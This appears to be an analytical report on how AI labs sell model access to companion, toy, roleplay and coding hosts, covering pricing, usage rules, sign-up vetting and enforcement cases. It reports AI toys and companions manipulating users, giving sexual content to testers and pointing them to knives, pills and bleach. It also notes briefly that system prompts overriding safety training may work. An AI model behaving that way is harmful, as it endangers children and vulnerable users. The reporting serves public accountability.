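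10^e = 13.8, which gives e = log₁₀ 13.8 ≈ 1.14

Customers bought 13.8 times as many Luna tokens at a tenth of the price, so they spent about 1.38 times as much on it as before.

This calculation uses a 90 per cent discount for all 19 days, but the discount was only 50 per cent for the first three. Allowing for that raises the estimated elasticity to about 1.2. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on the same day as the others and stayed at full price, grew by a factor of 1.11. If Luna's use would have grown as much without a discount, the original estimate, without the correction for the first three days, falls to about 1.09.

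A larger problem is that OpenRouter compared the discount period with 8–26 July, which covers the models' first weeks after their launch on 9 July. A cheap new model may gain users more slowly than a flagship such as Sol, so some of Luna's growth may have happened without the discount. Terra's use rose 5.6-fold after a much smaller price cut, which implies an elasticity of about 1.9. Luna's close match with Demirer and colleagues' estimate is therefore partly luck.

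The discounts showed how quickly a closed model can attract business. Luna and Terra's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other labs' share. But most other labs' traffic still grew, so a lot of the new use was probably work that customers hadn't been doing before.

Many customers stopped using the models just as quickly. Of the more than 100,000 who used Luna or Terra during the discount, about 32 per cent used either model in the six days after it ended. OpenRouter presents this as users staying after the discount expired, but OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in force, so Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at launch. Six days is also too short to distinguish customers who have left from those taking a break.

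OpenRouter's figures for the whole platform are harder to interpret. According to EconoTimes, paid token use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while the average price fell by 83 per cent. OpenRouter's elasticity measure was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. But the platform was growing rapidly anyway as people found new uses for AI, so when comparing periods it is easy to mistake that growth for a response to lower prices.

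### Where a host would go

An elasticity measures how use responds to a price change, but a lab that cuts off a host removes the model entirely. The effect on the host then depends on how good the next-best model is. Lisk's results give some idea of where the traffic would go. If one model's price rose by 10 per cent, use of an average model of the same type, open or closed, would rise by about 1.2 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for an average model of the other type.

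A host that lost one closed model would therefore probably try another closed model before an open-weight one, and would then be subject to a different lab's rules. But these are averages across OpenRouter, where programming is the largest use, and roleplay hosts may switch to open-weight models more readily.

Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025, open-weight models cost nearly 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score on an index of general intelligence. Most customers still stayed with closed models. They may have valued something the index doesn't measure, or trusted the labs that make them more on privacy and customer support.

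That price gap has since narrowed for some models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a similar index, at 60 per cent of the price. Some cheap closed models now cost no more than DeepSeek's. A host that switches to open weights today may save much less than it would have in 2025.

### What a coding tool would lose

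How much quality a coding tool would lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

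A coding tool that lost access to every closed model that day would have had to fall back on an open-weight model about as good as the best model of early September. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights became public, and such a lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. In Raschka's other examples, the lag at release ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo, which came out four weeks after Kimi).

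Other estimates are higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Labs can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may better predict how well a model performs on a host's own tasks. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6–18 months.

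How much a host loses by switching to open-weight models depends on the task. Mozilla estimates that open-weight and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that open-weight models reach 8–12-hour tasks about four months after closed ones. A tool that suggests the next few lines of code might work well with an open-weight model, but one that works on a large program overnight would fall behind competitors that still had the best closed model.

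Coding customers were also more loyal to particular models, at least in 2025. Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of programming spending on OpenRouter for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in their fifth month, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a similar share of the users who started in June. Later groups of users left much faster.

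Aubakirova and colleagues explain this as lock-in, in which customers adopt the first model that can do a difficult job and then build their systems around it. But customers may also stay because the model is still the best one for them, and retention figures can't show which reason applies. The figures also understate loyalty to labs, because a customer who moves to the same lab's next model counts as lost.

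DeepSeek's models, which people used mainly for roleplay and casual chat, had no such stable early groups. Some of their users left and came back a few months later, perhaps after trying other models. This would make sense if roleplayers can switch models easily, but Aubakirova and colleagues didn't measure retention separately for each use.

The capability gap matters much less to a roleplay host. The indexes mostly test skills such as mathematics, science and coding, which have little to do with playing a convincing character. By the autumn of 2025, 58 per cent of roleplay tokens on OpenRouter went to open-weight models despite the gap, so a roleplay host that lost access to every closed model could switch to models that many roleplayers already used.

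## What do labs require of hosts, and do they check before selling access?

The big labs set long lists of rules for hosts, but most labs require almost no information before selling access. A new customer supplies an email address and a payment card, accepts the terms and can begin building within minutes. After that, the labs rely mainly on monitoring to find hosts that break the rules.

### The rules now in force

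OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) all put new rules or terms into force in 2026. Anthropic's latest policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November.

The labs disagree most about sexual content. Anthropic bans explicit material, including "erotic chats", so a host can't run an explicit companion on Claude even if it verifies that every user is an adult. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, and an earlier version gave "sexual chatbots" as an example. Neither OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) nor SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) contains a general ban on sexual content for adults, though both forbid sexualising children. A host that wants to sell erotic roleplay therefore has at least two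 closed-model suppliers whose rules may allow it, though their models may still refuse.

Labs' rules on children often differ between their own apps and those of hosts. Google lets teenagers use Gemini, but its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbids hosts to use the API in any service aimed at under-18s or "likely to be accessed" by them. Anthropic restricts its own Claude app to adults but lets hosts serve children if they add safeguards. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* covers age verification, filtering and monitoring. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, but it allows toymakers to build products for younger children if they keep out content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and dangerous challenges.

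NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reports that DeepSeek bars under-13s from its own chatbot. But DeepSeek's models have open weights, so a toymaker can buy access to one from another provider without accepting DeepSeek's chatbot terms. The toymaker then has to follow only the licence on the weights and the provider's own rules.

| Lab | Minimum age for the lab's own chatbot | Hosts' products for minors | Sexual content for adults | Telling users that they are talking to AI |
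|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed, with limits on content | No general ban | No specific duty, but deceit and impersonation banned |
| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Banned | Required in each session or in the interface |
| Google | 13 | Banned | Banned if made for pornography or sexual gratification | Earlier policy banned passing off output as human work |
| SpaceXSI | 13 | No under-13 ban in its business terms as of March 2026 | No general ban | Hosts must be open about using AI |

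OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI have no rules specifically for companion apps. The closest ones concern manipulation. OpenAI forbids hosts to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic forbids products that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair their decision-making. A chatbot that claims it will suffer if the user leaves, as some did in De Freitas and colleagues' study, seems to break OpenAI's rule and perhaps Anthropic's. But neither lab defines manipulation in its policy, and a host could argue that a clingy character is fiction.

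The labs' rules on suicide are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI and Anthropic ban promoting or facilitating it, and SpaceXSI bans promoting critical harm to anyone's life. None of the three policies requires a host to notice that an adult is in crisis or to show a helpline number. A companion app that rarely pointed users towards help, like those in Liao, Lim and colleagues' crisis study, would not clearly break these rules unless it encouraged suicide.

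OpenAI now bars hosts from stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials, a rule that did not appear in its *Usage policies* (2025). A character like Character.AI's Therapist would probably break this rule by claiming to be qualified.

### Who is responsible for what

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), its contract for business customers, requires a host to hold its users to rules at least as protective of SpaceXSI as the lab's own. The host is liable for whatever its users do and must defend SpaceXSI against legal claims arising from the host's product. The contract generally caps each side's liability at a year's fees, but the cap doesn't apply to the host's breaches of the usage policy.

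SpaceXSI has no contract with the host's users. It may monitor traffic, block particular requests without warning, and end its contract with the host for any reason with 30 days' notice. Before suspending a host for a breach, it must normally give the host at least two business days to fix the problem, unless the breach is illegal or repeated.

These terms protect the lab better than they protect the public. A promise to cover a lab's legal costs is worth very little from a host as small as Seewa AI, and an injured user would have just as much trouble getting compensation from such a host.

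The labs keep some duties themselves. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger children, monitors API traffic, and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Anthropic leaves age checks and product design to hosts, which it calls "best positioned" to deal with the risks of their products. Google likewise makes the host responsible for choosing suitable safety settings. Leaving these tasks to the host makes sense when it is a large company with a safety team, but less sense when it is one developer who built a site in three weeks.

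When a host buys through another company, the lab's rules apply to it through contracts. Anthropic's policy also covers customers who get Claude from a cloud company or an authorised reseller. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI's models to its customers, has republished OpenAI's 2025 policy in its documentation. SpaceXSI lets a host's customers build products for their own users, but the first host remains liable for everyone. Each extra company in the chain makes it harder for the lab to know who, if anyone, is applying its rules.

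OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). This presumably covers aggregators such as OpenRouter and resellers such as Venice. Using an OpenAI model in an app doesn't by itself require approval, so a new companion app or talking toy still doesn't need it.

Some people who break the rules may not think of themselves as developers. Google offers its API for professional or business purposes, "not for consumer use", so a JanitorAI user who connects a personal Gemini key for private roleplay seems to break Google's terms, even if the story is innocent.

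### What a host can unlock

A host may use its system prompt to set the chatbot's character, tone and subject matter, but not to permit something the lab bans. All four labs also forbid attempts to get around their safeguards. A system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training therefore breaks the contract even if it doesn't work, though the HumaneBench results suggest it may well work.

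A host that wants looser limits has to ask for them or use the controls the lab provides. Google's API has adjustable safety settings, and Google may review apps that loosen them. Anthropic runs real-time filters in certain fields and lets customers apply for adjusted versions through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI makes exceptions for partners case by case. These exceptions apply only to the approved use and may require a written agreement.

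The labs also give hosts filtering tools. OpenAI's Moderation API has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it covers only text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the service is no substitute for dedicated detection of abuse images. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, March 2026) introduces ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight safety model. The policies cover six subjects, including romantic or violent roleplay, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). OpenAI calls them a starting point and doesn't guarantee that they will keep teenagers safe.

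Because gpt-oss-safeguard has open weights, a host can use it to screen any lab's model. But it did poorly on companion harms when Liao, Li and colleagues tested it with a different policy, so a companion host probably shouldn't rely on it alone. A host that doesn't check ages also has no good way to decide which users need the stricter policy.

### What a lab can see

OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect harm to minors on its services. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a mix of automated systems and human review. These methods can find explicit abuse but are less useful when the harm depends on who the user is, because a flirtatious chat with a 15-year-old may look the same as one with an adult until the child mentions school.

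OpenAI recommends that hosts give each user a code, and suggests making it by hashing the user's email address or username, which means running it through a formula that is hard to reverse. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can then give the host a more specific warning, and the host can trace the activity to one account. But the code doesn't show whether the user is a child, and a user the host has banned can get a new code by signing up with a new email address.

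A lab's data-retention terms determine how far back it can look. SpaceXSI normally deletes text within 30 days. If a host chooses zero data retention, SpaceXSI deletes the text when it delivers the reply or within an hour, whichever is sooner, and keeps no logs, even for safety. The same contract bars hosts from knowingly sending personal data without zero data retention. Companion chats are full of personal data, so a companion host that follows the contract will leave SpaceXSI with no record of them. SpaceXSI could still filter each request as it arrives, including any chat history the host attaches, but it couldn't look back over several weeks to see whether a user was getting worse.

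Google logs paying customers' prompts for a limited time to detect policy violations and make legally required disclosures. If a host uses the free version, staff may also read the text to improve Google's products. They see it without the account details, so this reading isn't designed to identify a host that breaks the rules.

### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested what labs ask new customers. It signed up as a toy company called "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The group's earlier research on toys had led OpenAI to suspend the maker of the Kumma bear, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports.

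PIRG reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked its testers "no substantive vetting questions" and required only basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number (summarised in Landymore, *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. The three platforms were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story. Anthropic's questions therefore didn't prevent PIRG from building the bear. NBC also found that customers who signed up with Anthropic as individuals, rather than organisations, never saw its extra guidelines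 on minors.

Google's conduct is the hardest to justify because it forbids hosts to make products for minors, yet it sold access to a self-described toy company without asking what the company planned to make. OpenAI and Anthropic allow children's products, so building PIRG's simulated toy bear on their platforms didn't necessarily break their rules. The bear was not on sale to children, so the test doesn't show what the labs' monitoring would catch once children were using such a toy.

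PIRG also found sellers claiming that more than 20 toys used OpenAI's models and that five used Google's. Some sellers misspelled the products' names or named both labs, so the claims may be false. A toymaker could also be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which it can download without passing any check.

OpenAI replied that every developer must follow its rules on minors, that it acts against those who don't, and that it uses classifiers to help enforce the rules. Anthropic told NBC that hosts must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI. Both replies described what hosts must do after they sign up, which didn't really address PIRG's complaint. Google and xAI didn't reply to NBC.

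R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, thinks it makes no sense for labs without child-safe chatbots to let "anyone with a credit card" use the same technology in a product for children. Faye Park, PIRG's president, objects to labs outsourcing child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about" (Park (2026), in *AI chatbots aren't for kids*). A host can make a model safer for children than the lab's own app, for example by limiting it to a few subjects and filtering every reply. But a lab that doesn't ask hosts about their safeguards can't tell which hosts have them.

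OpenAI once did more to vet apps. The changelog in its usage policies shows that it reviewed them in 2022. That October, it stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it also stopped requiring them to register their apps and relied on monitoring instead.

### Why labs select customers for their strongest models

Labs do choose their customers when they think a model is dangerous enough. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). They were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anyone could buy access,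 but customers who want adjusted cyber safeguards have to apply.

Anthropic's July 2026 privacy terms also provide for age and identity checks on consumer accounts, but the terms don't apply to commercial plans, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. Someone who wants to chat in Anthropic's own app may have to take a selfie, while a company that wants to offer Claude to thousands of people faces no checks under these terms.

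Labs probably have several reasons to screen for dangerous capabilities and not for vulnerable users. A single customer with a powerful hacking model could damage many organisations. Harm from a companion chatbot usually builds up over many conversations and depends on the host's product design, which a lab can't learn from a sign-up form. Almost any public chatbot will also have some vulnerable users, so screening for them would mean reviewing nearly every consumer host.

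Competition gives labs another reason not to vet roleplay hosts closely. A company that wanted Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April had few alternatives, if any, so Anthropic could choose its customers without losing many to rivals. But a roleplay host that dislikes a lab's questions can switch to another model the same day. And because labs' contracts make hosts responsible for their users, a lab may think a badly run companion app puts it at less risk than a cyberattack would.

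Yet questions at sign-up are better suited to screening toymakers than hackers, who have good reason to lie about what they'll use the model for. A toymaker has little reason to hide its product, and couldn't for long, because it has to advertise to parents. Cross told Futurism that in a lab's position, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children.

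### Whether labs should check more hosts

The best argument against vetting every host is the cost. A $30 review of a site as small as Seewa AI would cost a lab more than ten times what it would have earned from the site's first 5,000 messages on Claude Haiku 5.5, and over half of what it would have earned on Sonnet 5.5. Many small projects never attract more than a few users, so most of these reviews would protect very few people.

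A lab could instead wait to check a host until it grows, but spending is a poor measure of how many people a host reaches. With caching, $1,000 a month pays for about 225 of the earlier example's users on Sonnet 5.5 and more than 4,000 on Haiku 5.5. A spending threshold would flag a small coding tool long before a cheap companion app with thousands of lonely users. A threshold based on the number of users would work better, and a lab could estimate that number from user codes if it required hosts to send them. Some hosts would send false codes, but heavy traffic from only a handful of supposed users would look suspicious.

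Strict checks could also backfire if most of a rejected host's users end up on a worse model, which is a good reason not to reject hosts lightly. Simply asking hosts what they are building carries less of this risk, since few would abandon a model they liked because of two extra questions.

Privacy is a more serious concern. JanitorAI users can buy model access themselves, so an identity check on every API customer would link people's legal names to their sexual roleplay. A leak could be devastating, and Chat & Ask AI users have already had their messages exposed. Labs can avoid much of this risk by checking only companies that serve other people. Even then, a hobbyist host would find the paperwork harder than Character.AI would, so heavy checks would favour the biggest hosts.

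Checks for children's products would also miss many of the people at risk, because adult users in the crisis study fared no better than teenagers. To find the riskiest hosts, a lab would need to ask whether they offer companionship as well as how old their users are.

The case for asking every new customer a few questions is much stronger than the case for approving every app in advance. A lab could ask who the product is for and whether it offers companionship, show the customer the rules that apply, and have someone review the larger hosts that say they offer companionship. Honest developers would at least learn what the lab expects. If a developer lied, the lab could later use the false statement as a simple reason to cut off access.

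## What have labs done when hosts broke the rules?

Labs have sometimes acted against hosts for endangering users, once within a day of bad publicity. But few cases are known, and several of the hosts kept operating with another model. Labs have also cut off hosts and rivals for commercial reasons.

### The FoloToy case

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but customers could choose another model in a web portal, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

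PIRG, the consumer group that later ran the sign-up test, tried out the bear for its annual toy safety survey, *Toyland Report 2025* (U.S. PIRG Education Fund, 2025). AFP reports that when the researchers mentioned "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's own sexual preferences. In conversations of up to an hour, it explained sex positions. PIRG was surprised that the bear kept "introducing new sexual concepts of its own" (Malay Mail, 2025).

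The researchers were adults who raised the subject themselves, and few small children would do that. PIRG answers that children pick up such words from older siblings or at school, and that a toy shouldn't be able to hold a sexually explicit conversation at all.

When the bear ran on a model from another lab, Mistral, it also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches. Mistral isn't known to have taken any action.

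OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November (CNN, 2025, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*). OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. It didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders don't know whether FoloToy could regain access.

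Futurism reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products. Ten days after the suspension became public, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales, and said it had spent a week checking its toys and strengthening their safeguards. According to MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, it also pointed out that it was the only one of the three toy companies in PIRG's report to have stopped sales. In its statement, FoloToy attributes the pause to concern for child safety and doesn't mention OpenAI.

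### Which model the bear used afterwards

Nobody outside the companies has established which model Kumma ran on when it returned. FoloToy's website and portal gave conflicting information, and OpenAI's account contradicts some of it.

| Date | Evidence | Model or platform |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Options in FoloToy's portal, seen by Landymore | GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking |
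| Late November 2025 | FoloToy's website, as quoted by Gizmodo | GPT-4o |
| Late November 2025 | FoloToy's website, as described by AFP | Coze, a ByteDance platform |
| December 2025 | Harding's description of the bear | GPT-4o mini |
| March 2026 | FoloToy's claims, as reported by PIRG | GPT-5.1 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's reply to PIRG | No access to OpenAI's models |

OpenAI told PIRG the following March that FoloToy's access was still revoked, according to a later article by Landymore. Landymore and Gizmodo had earlier inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Harding may be describing a recording PIRG made before the changes, since the bear defines "kink" in it and PIRG said at the same time that the bear no longer did so.

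Coze fits OpenAI's account best, but that doesn't establish which model the bear used. Coze is a tool for building chatbots, and its international version has offered models from several labs, including OpenAI. A bear on Coze could therefore have used a ByteDance model or an OpenAI model that FoloToy didn't buy directly.

The GPT-5.1 options are harder to explain. OpenAI released that model two days before the suspension became public, so FoloToy must have added it to the portal either just before losing access or afterwards. FoloToy may have advertised a model it couldn't supply. Landymore suggests that it could also have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models or opened a new account under another name, which would probably have been easy, judging by PIRG's sign-up test. OpenAI could have narrowed down the possibilities by saying whether it had looked for other accounts and what it had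 found.

The bear's behavior improved, whichever model it was using. In December 2025, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kinks. PIRG tested it again for its 2026 survey and found that it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The changes seem to have lasted a year, although a week was a short time to audit every product.

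It is unclear how much difference OpenAI's suspension made. FoloToy had already begun withdrawing the bear, and it faced worldwide press coverage just before Christmas. The suspension may have led the company to withdraw all its toys instead of just the bear, but the publicity alone might have had much the same effect.

### Two toys that OpenAI isn't known to have cut off

The Chinese company Alilo advertised a toy rabbit as running on GPT-4o mini. In December 2025, PIRG reported that the rabbit had discussed kink with its researchers. This time, OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. It was investigating whether Alilo was using its API in some other way, but doesn't appear to have announced what it found.

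Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. A year later, the rabbit still gave sexually explicit answers, including advice on restraints and floggers. It also helped researchers look for bleach, knives and plastic bags.

Two toys failed PIRG's tests, and a year later FoloToy's passed but the other didn't. OpenAI had cut off FoloToy, so this is what one would expect if suspensions work. But FoloToy also received far more bad publicity, and with only two toys to compare, one can't tell whether the suspension or the publicity led to the improvement.

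The Alilo case also shows that a host can use a lab's name to sell its product even when the lab has no account to suspend. OpenAI had no account under Alilo's name. The rabbit may have used an OpenAI model through a reseller, or it may never have used one.

The same problem came up in November 2026 with Pixie-Paw, Contixo's plush cat for children aged three and over. NBC News found that the cat described massacres and gang rape in detail (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Contixo says on its website that the cat runs on ChatGPT, but nobody has identified the exact model, according to *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026). Large retailers withdrew the cat after NBC's reporters contacted them. OpenAI isn't known to have acted. Amazon also removed Alilo's toys (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over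 child safety concerns*).

Some services also run on stolen or illicitly resold access, so a lab's terms don't constrain them. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating accusations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had routed users' prompts to Claude (Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*).

### AI Dungeon and Project December

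The earliest well-known cases date from 2021, when OpenAI still approved each app that used GPT-3. AI Dungeon, a text game from the company Latitude, was one of the best-known early apps to use the model. Players typed what they wanted to do, and the model continued the story.

In the spring of 2021, a new OpenAI monitoring system found that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately, as Tom Simonite reported in WIRED that May. The game had used GPT-3 for about nine months by then.

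Latitude quickly introduced a filter and said staff might read private stories the filter flagged. Many players were furious. The filter blocked harmless text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and people who had written intimate but lawful stories didn't want strangers reading them.

Some players left for NovelAI, a storytelling service that launched that summer. It used open-weight models, so OpenAI had no power over it. It also encrypted its customers' stories and advertised its lack of censorship. In August, Latitude stopped reviewing unpublished stories by hand and announced that it would send requests that broke a supplier's stricter rules to a model it ran itself. By the end of the year, it had replaced GPT-3 in its premium version with a model from another lab, AI21.

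OpenAI's demand led Latitude to build safeguards it had previously lacked. But OpenAI ended up with no influence over Latitude's premium game or over the players who had left. AI Dungeon still checks replies, now with scores from another company, so a host that loses a strict supplier doesn't always abandon moderation.

Project December was much smaller. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built it in 2020 to let people design and talk to their own characters. In July 2021, Jason Fagone of the San Francisco Chronicle wrote about Joshua Barbeau, who had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. The article brought in many new users, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota.

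OpenAI then looked at the site and, according to Katyanna Quach in The Register, asked Rohrer to filter the replies, monitor conversations automatically and stop users from creating their own bots. Rohrer refused because he considered the conversations private and thought the site would be pointless if users couldn't create bots. OpenAI ended his access at the start of September, and he kept the site running on less capable models.

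None of OpenAI's conditions took effect, so its action made Project December's chatbots less fluent without adding any safeguards. A weaker model may be less persuasive, which could reduce some risks, but it may also respond less well to a grieving person. OpenAI hadn't publicly identified a user whom the site had harmed. The dispute was about whether an open-ended companion needed supervision before anything went wrong.

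### Later roleplay and persona cases

JanitorAI is the best-known roleplay site to have clashed with a lab since then. Its users say OpenAI sent it a cease-and-desist letter in mid-2023. The site kept operating, as Latitude's product did. The evidence is second-hand, so the case isn't in the table below.

Labs can also cut off individual JanitorAI users who connect their own accounts, as one user said Google had done. This puts hardly any pressure on the site, because its other users can go on as before.

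Delphi, a company that makes chatbots imitating real people, built Dean.Bot for a group supporting Dean Phillips in the 2024 Democratic presidential primary. The bot spoke in Phillips's voice. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had suspended Delphi's account within days of the bot's launch, citing its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without consent.

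Delphi took the bot down. The group behind it had wanted to switch to open-weight models, so the prohibited use could have continued if Delphi had agreed. The New Hampshire primary was only days away, which left little time to rebuild it.

### Cut-offs with commercial motives

In June 2025, Anthropic reduced the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly close to buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the capacity for Claude 3 models that it sold directly to Windsurf.

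Speaking about Windsurf at a TechCrunch event, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of harming anyone.

Windsurf looked for capacity from other sellers of Claude, promoted Google's Gemini and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Google hired Mohan, and another company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. The episode lasted about six weeks.

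At the start of August, WIRED's Kylie Robison reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's staff had been using the model through the API, and Anthropic said this broke its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that labs normally test one another's models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI wasn't offering Claude to the public, so it wasn't acting as a host, but the case shows that Anthropic will enforce a commercial rule against a powerful customer.

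The 2026 disputes were about price. Anthropic sells Claude both by the token and through flat monthly subscriptions intended for its own apps. Some third-party tools, including the coding agent OpenCode, let users log in with a subscription and so avoid paying by the token. On 9 January, Anthropic blocked tools that imitated its coding program, Claude Code. Its automated systems also banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

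In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent) and similar tools. Subscribers could still use Claude with these tools if they paid extra. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools.

Anthropic faced the same problem as a companion host that charges a flat fee. Its largest personal plan cost $200 a month. Anthropic later gave $0.58 as an example price for an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5. At that rate, an agent running nonstop for 30 days would use about $418 of tokens at list price, much more than a person who stops to eat and sleep.

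Google had acted in February against subscribers who used OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding tool. Some who paid about $250 a month lost access without warning. Mohan, by then at Google, said the extra traffic was harming the service for other customers. Google later offered users who hadn't known about the rule a way to regain access.

### Comparing the cases

The table includes demands and investigations as well as cut-offs. "Time to act" runs from the best public starting point, which differs between cases.

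| Date | Host | Lab | Stated reason | Who found the breach | Time to act | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | AI Dungeon | OpenAI | Sexual stories about children | OpenAI's monitoring | About nine months after the game adopted GPT-3 | Added a filter, then changed models |
| September 2021 | Project December | OpenAI | Host refused filters, monitoring and limits on custom bots | OpenAI, after the host asked for a larger quota | About a year after launch | Continued on other models |
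| January 2024 | Delphi (Dean.Bot) | OpenAI | Campaigning and impersonation | The bot was public and in the news | Days after launch | Took the bot down |
| June 2025 | Windsurf | Anthropic | Expected sale to OpenAI, limited capacity | No breach alleged | Weeks after reports of the sale, with under five days' notice | Used other suppliers, then regained access |
| August 2025 | OpenAI (internal use) | Anthropic | Use of Claude by a competitor | Anthropic | Unknown | Kept access for safety tests |
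| November 2025 | FoloToy | OpenAI | Endangering or sexualising minors | PIRG | One day after PIRG's report | Added safeguards, resumed sales within two weeks |
| December 2025 | Alilo | OpenAI | Investigation only | PIRG | No suspension announced | Failed PIRG's tests again |
| January and April 2026 | OpenCode, OpenClaw and similar tools | Anthropic | Use of subscriptions outside their intended apps | Anthropic | Months after OpenCode's users began | Users paid more or changed models |
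| February 2026 | OpenClaw | Google | Strain on Antigravity | Google | Weeks after the tool became popular | Google offered some users a way back |
| November 2026 | Contixo | Unknown | No lab action known | NBC News | None known | Retailers withdrew the toy |

Outsiders found the breach in all three toy cases. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to protect minors, yet it acted on Kumma only after PIRG published its report. AI Dungeon shows that a lab's monitoring can work when the text itself is obviously forbidden, but a toy's conversation about matches may look harmless unless the lab knows that a five-year-old could be listening.

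The labs needed much less outside help in the commercial cases because they didn't have to judge whether a conversation was harmful. A lab can recognise a program imitating Claude Code by the form of its requests, and it can look up which company owns an account.

Only FoloToy's users clearly got a safer version of the same product. Dean.Bot's users lost the product. AI Dungeon's players got stricter moderation for a few months and then a choice of looser services. Project December's users got much the same product on a worse model.

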